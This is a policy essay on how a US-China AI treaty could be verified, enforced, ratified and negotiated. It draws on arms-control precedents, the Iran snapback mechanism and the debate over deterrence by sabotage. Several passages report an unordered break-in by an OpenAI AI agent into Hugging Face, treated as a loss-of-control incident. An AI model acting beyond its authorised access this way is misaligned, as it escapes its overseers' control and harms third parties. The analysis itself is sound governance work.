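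The most severe responses are to leave the treaty or threaten force. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft could demand more monitoring, make a violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. However, the accused government would be one of the two judging the case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists how responses should escalate as an open question.

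### Notice periods and breakout time

A right to withdraw lets a country escape its own limits when another violates the treaty, but it also gives a country that wants to race a legal way out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The member must explain those events, but decides for itself whether they are serious enough. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it lifted the suspension and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

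The protection a notice period gives depends partly on breakout time. American officials said the 2015 nuclear deal would keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. If a country in that position gave three months' notice and obeyed the limits until the notice expired, the others would have 15 months' warning. If its breakout time were one month, they would have four. A country that cheated in secret would give no notice, so only its breakout time would protect the others.

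Arms control treaties have differed widely in how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. New START required three months, the first START treaty six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. Finke recommends four months for an AI treaty, which is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

If the notice period is long, the honest party might have to keep observing limits that its rival had already broken. The Vienna Convention's usual procedure for suspending a treaty over a breach also takes at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". An AI treaty should probably combine a long notice period for ordinary withdrawal with a right to suspend specific limits within days of a confirmed violation.

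### Would the response come in time?

A response has to take effect before the violator has gained an advantage that nobody can reverse:

detection delay + decision time + response time < time from violation to decisive advantage

Suppose it takes four months to detect a secret project, two to confirm the evidence and choose a response, and three for the response to take effect. If the project needs 12 months to gain a decisive advantage, those nine months leave three to spare. But if AI speeds up research so much that the project needs only six, the response comes three months too late.

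Governments can take longer to decide how to respond to a violation than to detect it. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose its first sanctions on Iran until December 2006. Governments could save time by agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests having slower but more reliable checks ready, such as sending inspectors or going through computer logs, for when the first monitor raises an alarm.

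Slowing the development that the treaty permits can increase the time on the right-hand side. Suppose that when the treaty starts, it would take 24 months of full-speed work to build an AI that brings a decisive advantage. The table shows the position two years later.

| Permitted speed of development | Full-speed work remaining | Lead a cheat gains in six secret months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
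| Full speed | None | None |
| Half speed | 12 months | 3 months |
| Quarter speed | 18 months | 4½ months |
| Complete stop | 24 months | 6 months |

A slower pace leaves a state that cheats with more work to do, but also lets it pull ahead faster. Unless development stops, the safety margin shrinks every month. If the response took nine months, a half-speed treaty would stop being safe after 30 months, when only nine months of full-speed work remained. A quarter-speed treaty would stay safe for five years. The governments would have to use that time to speed up detection or to learn how to build the next models safely.

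These figures assume that the cheat can work as fast as an entire open industry, which a small hidden project could not.

Chip controls could further slow a state that broke the treaty. If half of a country's chips were in data centres abroad, it would lose them as soon as the host governments cut off access. If progress were proportional to the number of chips, 12 months of work would then take 24. The real delay would probably be shorter, because some research depends more on ideas than on chips.

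Finke describes a stronger version from earlier proposals, in which the parties hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. The parties could respond almost immediately, but today's chips are not secure enough for such a system.

Destroying chips would lengthen breakout time the most, because a violator would first have to learn to make new ones, which is slow and hard to hide. Scher and colleagues are not convinced that the added time would be worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

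### How the Iran deal got around the veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. Under a mechanism known as snapback, the Security Council would instead vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them.

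According to UN News (2025), any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If it did not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically, so a veto could only help bring them back.

Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one failed without a veto. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reports that a last attempt to delay the sanctions by six months also got only four votes. The sanctions that returned on 27 September included an arms embargo, a ban on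 trade in missile technology and an asset freeze.

The snapback mechanism worked as its designers intended, but members of the Security Council still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, Russia and China say that the European governments had lost the right to trigger snapback, partly because they had violated the deal themselves, and blame the crisis on the American withdrawal in 2018. They also argue that the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025, when the resolution behind the deal was due to expire.

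Snapback restored the sanctions but not the expert panel that would monitor them. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal on 17 September 2026, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported it. The sanctions committee had no chair and could not do any work.

The sanctions did not make Iran cooperate either. It moved to suspend its latest agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A year later, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council, as Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. Britain's ambassador said that inspectors had not had access to Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several of them.

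Snapback would be much harder to use against the United States or China. In 2015 the five permanent members gave up their veto over sanctions on Iran. For an AI treaty, Washington and Beijing would have to give up their veto over sanctions on themselves. They would also have to agree on the sanctions first, because the UN has none on either country to restore. Even then, a violator could obstruct the monitoring, as Russia and China have done for Iran, and few governments would want to cut trade with an economy of that size.

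The two countries could use the same idea without the UN. The United States, for example, could make its export licences for chips expire every 90 days unless it confirmed that China was complying. China could do the same with rare earths. Neither country could veto the penalty against it, because the penalty would take effect if its rival did nothing. But either could let the licences expire over an unrelated dispute.

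The treaty would also have to specify whether a party that had stopped complying could still use the mechanism. The United States tried to trigger the Iran snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some writers think that countries will deter each other with threats of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if a country tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, at first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and in an extreme case by military force.

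The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after being attacked. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain the difference. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can fire back, D is the damage if it does, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1 and D is 100, an attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102 when π is one half, or more than 910 when π is one tenth. Well-protected weapons therefore discourage an attack. But the paper assumes that the winner of an AI race would dominate the loser completely, so the loser could not retaliate afterwards. If that is right, any threat has to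 work before the race is over.

Critics object that nobody knows what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors, is a usable threshold. They add that deterrence can work even when thresholds are vague. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat.

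This reply is only partly convincing. Most people would recognise an attack that blacked out the American power grid, but AI is taking over research gradually. People in San Francisco could see METR's finding that AI help had nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic as an early warning, while officials in Beijing could treat it as an emergency.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a related objection. A country that stops its project because of a threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would still be useful, because the country would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. That is a reasonable case for using threats to slow a determined rival, but in making it they concede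 that the threats might not stop one.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the two countries cannot see each other's progress well enough. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service and appear to be racing to superintelligence, or American spies might count chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than they had expected.

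False alarms would be a serious problem even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is really trying to seize a decisive lead, and that spies raise the alarm in 90% of the years when it is trying and 10% of the years when it isn't. Only about one alarm in six would be genuine. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, about two in three would be genuine.

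The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could start a war between nuclear powers. Each government might attack early because it feared that the other was about to. Even unjustified fears of a disarming first strike could make leaders "quick on the trigger in a crisis", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* puts it. Better protection for AI projects might not help. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

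Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself. In their view, governments would consider sabotage with or without a theory of deterrence, and agreed escalation ladders would at least make their behaviour more predictable. They also say deterrence does not require knowing who carried out an attack, because the aim is only to stop the project.

Nobody ordered the Hugging Face break-in, which makes the point about attribution less reassuring. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory without orders, Beijing could easily mistake it for deliberate sabotage and retaliate.

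### A substitute for a treaty, or a reason to sign one?

MAIM's simplest form needs spies and a credible threat but no treaty, so it appeals to people who think the United States and China will never agree on one. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years while governments build something more stable, and they call its escalation ladders and inspections "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. They doubt that governments would hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and think the risk of sabotage could be one.

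The argument has some force, because a government that expects its rivals to disable a secret project has less to gain from cheating, and the promise of mutual restraint becomes easier to keep. MAIM also needs much of what a treaty would provide, especially reliable information about what large data centres are doing. Without that information, MAIM would probably be more dangerous than the cheating it was meant to prevent.

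However, the threat of sabotage could make a treaty harder to negotiate. A register of data centres would double as a list of targets, so a government that feared attack would have a reason to leave sites off it. The two countries could reduce this problem by promising not to interfere with declared sites while inspectors had full access to them. Each government would then have a reason to declare its sites, because the promise would not protect hidden ones. The American and Soviet governments made a similar promise in 1972, when they agreed not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance with their missile treaties.

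## Could Washington and Beijing ratify a treaty and keep to it?

An American president who signed an AI treaty would need votes from the opposing party to ratify it, and a later president could probably withdraw from it without anyone's approval. In China the Communist Party's leaders would decide, so ratification would be easy if they wanted the treaty, but it is less certain that China would keep to it.

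### Three American routes

American law defines "treaty" more narrowly than international law does, as an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the senators present approve it. That takes 67 votes if every senator attends. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for Congress, cites estimates that more than 90% of the country's international agreements are executive agreements instead.

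| Route | Who must approve | Example | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | New START | Alone, in practice |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses | NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico | Probably alone, unless Congress has restricted withdrawal |
| Sole executive agreement | Only the president | The 1973 Vietnam peace agreement | Alone |

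All three bind the United States under international law, but a president acting alone can promise much less. He could probably turn the AI incident channel into a legal duty, because it mainly commits the government, but he could not create new crimes or a new licensing system for AI companies. Existing laws give him some power over companies, but the next president can stop using it. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

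A treaty that limited AI development would almost certainly have to go through Congress. According to Mulligan, some scholars consider approval by a majority in both houses a complete alternative to a Senate treaty, while others argue that arms control requires two-thirds of the Senate. Congress has used the majority route for arms control before, when it approved the SALT I missile freeze by joint resolution in 1972. But even this route often requires 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end the debate.

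Even a treaty approved by 67 senators might not bind any company, because American courts cannot enforce many treaty provisions until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Prison sentences for illegal training runs would certainly need such a law. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and China would have to accept any that changed the treaty's obligations.

Updating a treaty's compute thresholds would be less of a problem. The United States and Mexico have a commission for their border and shared rivers, and the American government can approve the commission's decisions case by case without returning to the Senate.

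### What the Senate has refused and accepted

In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that lacked targets for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but President Bill Clinton never sent Kyoto to the Senate. An AI treaty with equal limits on China would meet the objection about developing countries, but the economic objection would be much harder to answer.

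In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Senators could similarly doubt that inspectors would find a small hidden AI project and that the United States could stay strong while obeying an AI treaty's limits.

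The Senate has approved other treaties, including the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. In 2022 it voted 69 to 27 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down another group of refrigerants, with support from American manufacturers that sold the replacements. The majorities have shrunk, but two-thirds is still possible when industry supports a treaty. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so an AI treaty would need support from both. A Republican president might win that support more easily, as Ronald Reagan did for the INF Treaty, because senators who distrust China would be less likely to suspect him of weakness.

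### How easily a president can leave

The US Constitution does not mention leaving treaties. Members of Congress sued when President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan and when President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, but the courts declined to decide who had the power to end a treaty. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory to observe military activity.

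Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that leaving an agreement should require the same kind of approval as joining it, but in practice presidents leave when they choose. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, find Koh's theory compelling but note that courts have not tested it.

Overwhelming Senate support does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty either. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention unanimously, but Trump ordered the United States to leave it and 65 other organisations and treaties in a single memorandum in January 2026, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). Since 2002, the United States has also left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, and the Paris Agreement twice.

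Nevitt and Patel think a future president could rely on the Senate's 1992 vote to rejoin the climate convention. That would work because the other members are keeping the convention in force. A treaty between only the United States and China would end if either left, and Beijing could demand better terms to revive it.

Even a small risk of US withdrawal adds up over two decades. If a treaty began in 2030 and each new presidential term brought a 10% risk of withdrawal, the treaty would have a 66% chance of surviving the four terms that begin between 2033 and 2045. If the risk were 20% per term, the chance of survival would fall to 41%. These percentages are only illustrative, but Chinese negotiators will presumably make a similar estimate before they make concessions.

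Congress could try to make it harder for a president to leave the treaty. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though a president might dispute it on the grounds the Justice Department gave in 2020. Domestic laws would probably be more durable. If Congress required AI companies to report incidents, that duty could remain in force after a president left the treaty.

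### How China ratifies

China's cabinet, the State Council, concludes treaties. Under a 1990 law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 legislators that meets roughly every two months, must approve important treaties before the president ratifies them. These include any that conflict with existing Chinese law, so an AI treaty with real limits would probably need the committee's approval. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself.

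How quickly China ratifies a treaty depends on what the party leadership wants. In September 2016 the Standing Committee approved the Paris Agreement on the same day that Xi and Obama met in Hangzhou and handed their ratification documents to the United Nations. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but has still not ratified it.

Under the 1990 law, leaving a treaty should also follow a procedure similar to joining it, much as Koh recommends for the United States. This offers little protection when the same leaders control every step. China has no elections that could bring an opponent of the treaty to power, but Xi would be in his nineties by the mid-2040s, so the treaty would almost certainly have to survive a change of leader.

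### Does Beijing keep its agreements?

China has a poor record on some agreements that matter greatly to it. In 2017 its foreign ministry called the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong a historical document that no longer had practical significance, and in 2021 Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of it. In a binding 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown found that it bought none of the extra $200 billion, though the pandemic explains part of the shortfall.

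The closest precedent for AI may be Xi's promise to Obama in 2015 that China would not hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Such attacks declined for a time, although the decline had started before the promise. In late 2018, a senior American official said China was breaking the promise.

The record is better on narrow technical duties. China admits chemical weapons inspectors, acted against illegal CFC-11 producers after foreign scientists detected the gas, and has usually changed its rules after losing cases at the World Trade Organization, although often late or only partly. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* also cites the two countries' talks on military safety at sea as evidence that they can sustain a regular, narrow dialogue. Even these talks depended on wider relations, since Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 after House Speaker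 Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and resumed them only in 2024.

China therefore seems most likely to comply when outsiders can check a specific duty and the Communist Party does not see its own authority or territory at stake. A rule on reporting incidents could meet both conditions, but one that put American inspectors inside Huawei's data centres would not. American withdrawals from treaties give Beijing similar reasons to doubt Washington, although leaving a treaty lawfully does not break it.

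### What Beijing could impose on its companies

The Chinese leadership can act quickly when it decides to restrain an industry. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to start. The next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, and limited children to around three hours of online games a week.

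Controlling frontier AI requires more technical knowledge. In an opinion article in Delo, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin describe China's oversight as divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies. Many of the best specialists work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal logs. Officials from two of the agencies have visited AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing such models.

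China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for many public services but do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally. They would therefore not have applied to the internal model behind most of OpenAI's July incident.

### Who in the United States wants limits

VOA quotes Trump as opposing anything that would "control or stifle" AI. One of his executive orders rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But his government may have more informal influence than this suggests. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that it already runs a "de-facto licensing regime" for American models.

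The main formal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to an India Narrative report relayed by IANS, the accord is a single page under which companies should have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it. The same day, he told his science adviser to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days.

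Anthropic and OpenAI both say they support slower development, but that is not the same as supporting a treaty. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum safety rules and lets states go further. He also backs three bills that would tighten controls on chip technology, which might make China less willing to negotiate. Anthropic now has public shareholders, after raising $81 billion in a record share sale in November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, according to WPXI. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down.

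Nvidia has much more to lose from a ceiling on compute. Data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July (Observer, *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings*, 2026). A year before he resigned as chief executive on 12 November, Huang said it was vital that America win "by racing ahead". He also opposed limits on chip sales to China (finanzen.ch, *NVIDIA-Aktie dreht ins Minus*, 2025), so a treaty that capped training but reopened the Chinese market would offer Nvidia something in return. Huang's successor may take a different view.

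The strictest proposal in Congress is the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the training of any model above 10²⁵ FLOP until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would direct American policy towards international agreements. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, though its sponsors can introduce it again. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to make the ban and a pause top priorities. More moderate oversight has bipartisan support, and in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed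 up bills on it.

### What Americans think

In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

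How much people care about staying ahead of China in AI depends on how pollsters ask. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when voters were asked to choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026 did not make people choose between the two. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but also wanted development to slow down.

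Only a treaty that slowed both countries and preserved the American lead would give American voters everything they asked for, and China is unlikely to sign one that openly preserves that lead. General support for caution is also weak evidence of how voters would react to Chinese inspectors in a data centre in Tennessee.

### Officials, scientists and companies in China

Chinese officials want AI to be both controllable and widespread. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said in January 2025 that nobody can confidently press the accelerator if the brakes are unreliable. That August, the State Council set a target of more than 90% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2030. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes preparing for AI emergencies as a growing priority in Beijing. But a commentary published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University,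 criticises China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for its renewed dialogue with Washington.

Some leading Chinese scientists go further than the officials. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in calling for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. These scientists could help draft a treaty, but they do not speak for the Chinese government.

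Chinese companies, much like their American rivals, are divided between safety and ambition. Delo describes a framework that the developer Z.ai is preparing with the consultancy Concordia AI. It would allow full release of the safest models, stage the release of riskier ones and hold back the most dangerous until a review was complete. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, so a ban would keep at least one major Chinese company from pursuing that goal.

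The Chinese public seems more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The survey may overstate Chinese enthusiasm, because Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes. The results also don't show what people in China think about a treaty.

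### What companies need not tell their governments

The incident channel depends on reports from companies, but Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require such reports have stalled in Congress, and the White House Accord does not require them either. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on a reporting system, but the force is not a regulator.

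Some states have acted first. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it as a loss of control. Even if OpenAI had been required to report it, a report filed on the fifteenth day after the company made the connection would have reached Sacramento on 4 August, and the incident channel would not have passed it on to Beijing.

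China has a stricter rule for cybersecurity. Since November 2025, most companies that run computer networks have had to report serious incidents within four hours. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese bank's network, the bank would probably have to tell the authorities. But a developer that stopped its agent just before it escaped might not have to report the near miss, even though that could be the more useful warning.

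### Which laws would have to come first

If a treaty required the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents, each country would need a domestic law requiring companies to report them. That law should cover internal models and near misses, and give companies hours or a few days to report once they have good reason to suspect an incident. The American law would also have to name an agency to receive the reports and let it pass technical details to Beijing without breaking export controls.

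Agreed tests would require more, because governments or licensed evaluators would need a legal right to see unreleased models, enough computing power to test them and staff who understand the results. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year, according to Delo, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Voluntary access is not a full substitute for a legal right. Companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, thezvi reports, partly to protect their intellectual property. China would need to give one body the authority and expertise that it now divides among many. It would also need to make companies submit open models for testing before they publish the weights.

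Limits on training would come last, since they need a register of chips, powers to stop a training run and penalties for companies that ignore an order. Foreign inspectors would also need a legal right to enter private American sites. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required similar access, in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, so Beijing would probably want to clarify that treaty inspectors were exempt.

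Neither country needs a treaty to begin this work. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls "AI safety in parallel" modest and pragmatic but vital. If each government feared the other would delay, they could set a common date for their reporting laws and postpone any limits until both laws were in force.

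## By what route could a treaty come about, and how soon?

Even with good domestic laws in place, somebody would have to propose a treaty and persuade both powers to join it. The United States and China could strike a deal and invite others to join. Other countries could write a treaty and hope the two powers join later. Or a large group that includes both powers could begin with a framework convention, which contains only general duties, and add limits later in separate treaties called protocols.

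### A deal that others join

After almost five years of talks, American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty within two weeks in Moscow in July 1963. Their governments then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 signed it that year. The United States and the Soviet Union also presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971, which other governments then negotiated over.

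A bilateral deal suits AI because the United States and China produce nearly all frontier models and only two governments would have to agree. Trump would probably also find a two-country deal easier to accept than global rules.

But countries that did not help write the deal might refuse to join it. China called the test ban a fraud in 1963 and exploded its first bomb the next year. Resentment of the two AI powers is already easy to find. At a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called it "an extremely dangerous development" that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports. Still,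 refusals would do little harm while the two powers remain so far ahead.

### A coalition that starts without them

A coalition began to form around *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. Its signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

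On the first day, 22 leaders signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. By about 21 November, 32 countries and the Commission had signed, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. On 22 September, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

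The Call is a political commitment. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency or testing regime and sets no thresholds. Governments would therefore still have to negotiate everything that would make it a treaty.

France started its own initiative, the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together to sign on 9 November. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, a public collection of test results and better warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promised to build in ways to interrupt their systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers among the signatories around 21 November, and two days later Macron spoke of 18 heads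 of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Treasury Secretary Bessent attended the meeting, but this did not commit the United States to the text. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

On 1 December several European Union ministers called for firmer measures. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said before a meeting in Brussels that the EU should initiate an international agreement on safe AI. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that he considers companies' voluntary promises insufficient and wants to move beyond studies and ministerial statements. Hungary has proposed a team of EU experts who would join developers during training and testing and could slow or stop a model they judged too risky.

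The French and Estonian ministers also spoke in favour of international cooperation. But these were individual remarks rather than a joint decision, and the ministers' priorities differed. Germany's digital minister stressed that Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. EU heads of government will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

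The coalition's next large meeting could be the Geneva AI Summit on 21–22 June 2027, part of the series that began at Bletchley. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* lists two priorities, prosperity and trustworthy AI, and neither requires a treaty. Britain will also chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the position to broker a global AI agreement. The G20 may be the better opportunity because the United States and China both belong to it, if Washington drops its objection to the group governing AI.

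Coalitions of this kind have a poor record of bringing in both powers. Neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court or the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits them.

The ozone talks are a better precedent. In 1983 Norway, Finland and Sweden proposed worldwide limits on CFCs, and the United States soon backed international controls. But it had already banned most CFC spray cans at home, so the first step the Nordic countries wanted would have required little change from it. A coalition that wants American support for an AI treaty would do well to start with duties that American companies already accept, such as outside testing.

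### How much is market access worth?

Countries without frontier developers can still set conditions for selling to their customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members pool their markets and require AI companies to pass safety tests and independent audits to sell there. Macron wants to make acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition for market access. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *Statement* and urges every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

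The EU already uses its market this way. To operate there, developers of general-purpose models must give regulators technical documentation and publish summaries of their training data. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* adds that the most advanced models face closer oversight for risks such as loss of control, and that fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover. A single country can also have some influence. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices and age checks.

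This pressure works only if complying costs a developer less than leaving the coalition's markets. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 a year, 20 of it from those markets. It will accept a rule that costs less than 20 a year and leave if the rule costs more. Independent tests might cost 1 or 2. A ceiling on capability would reduce its profits everywhere and could easily cost 50, so the coalition could not impose one even if its share of the developer's profits doubled.

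A sales ban also doesn't stop research. A company could keep training a forbidden model and use it internally, or offer Europeans an older one. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights for free have less to lose from exclusion, because anyone can still download them.

The US government could retaliate as well. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A government that depends on American military protection might give way well before an AI company did.

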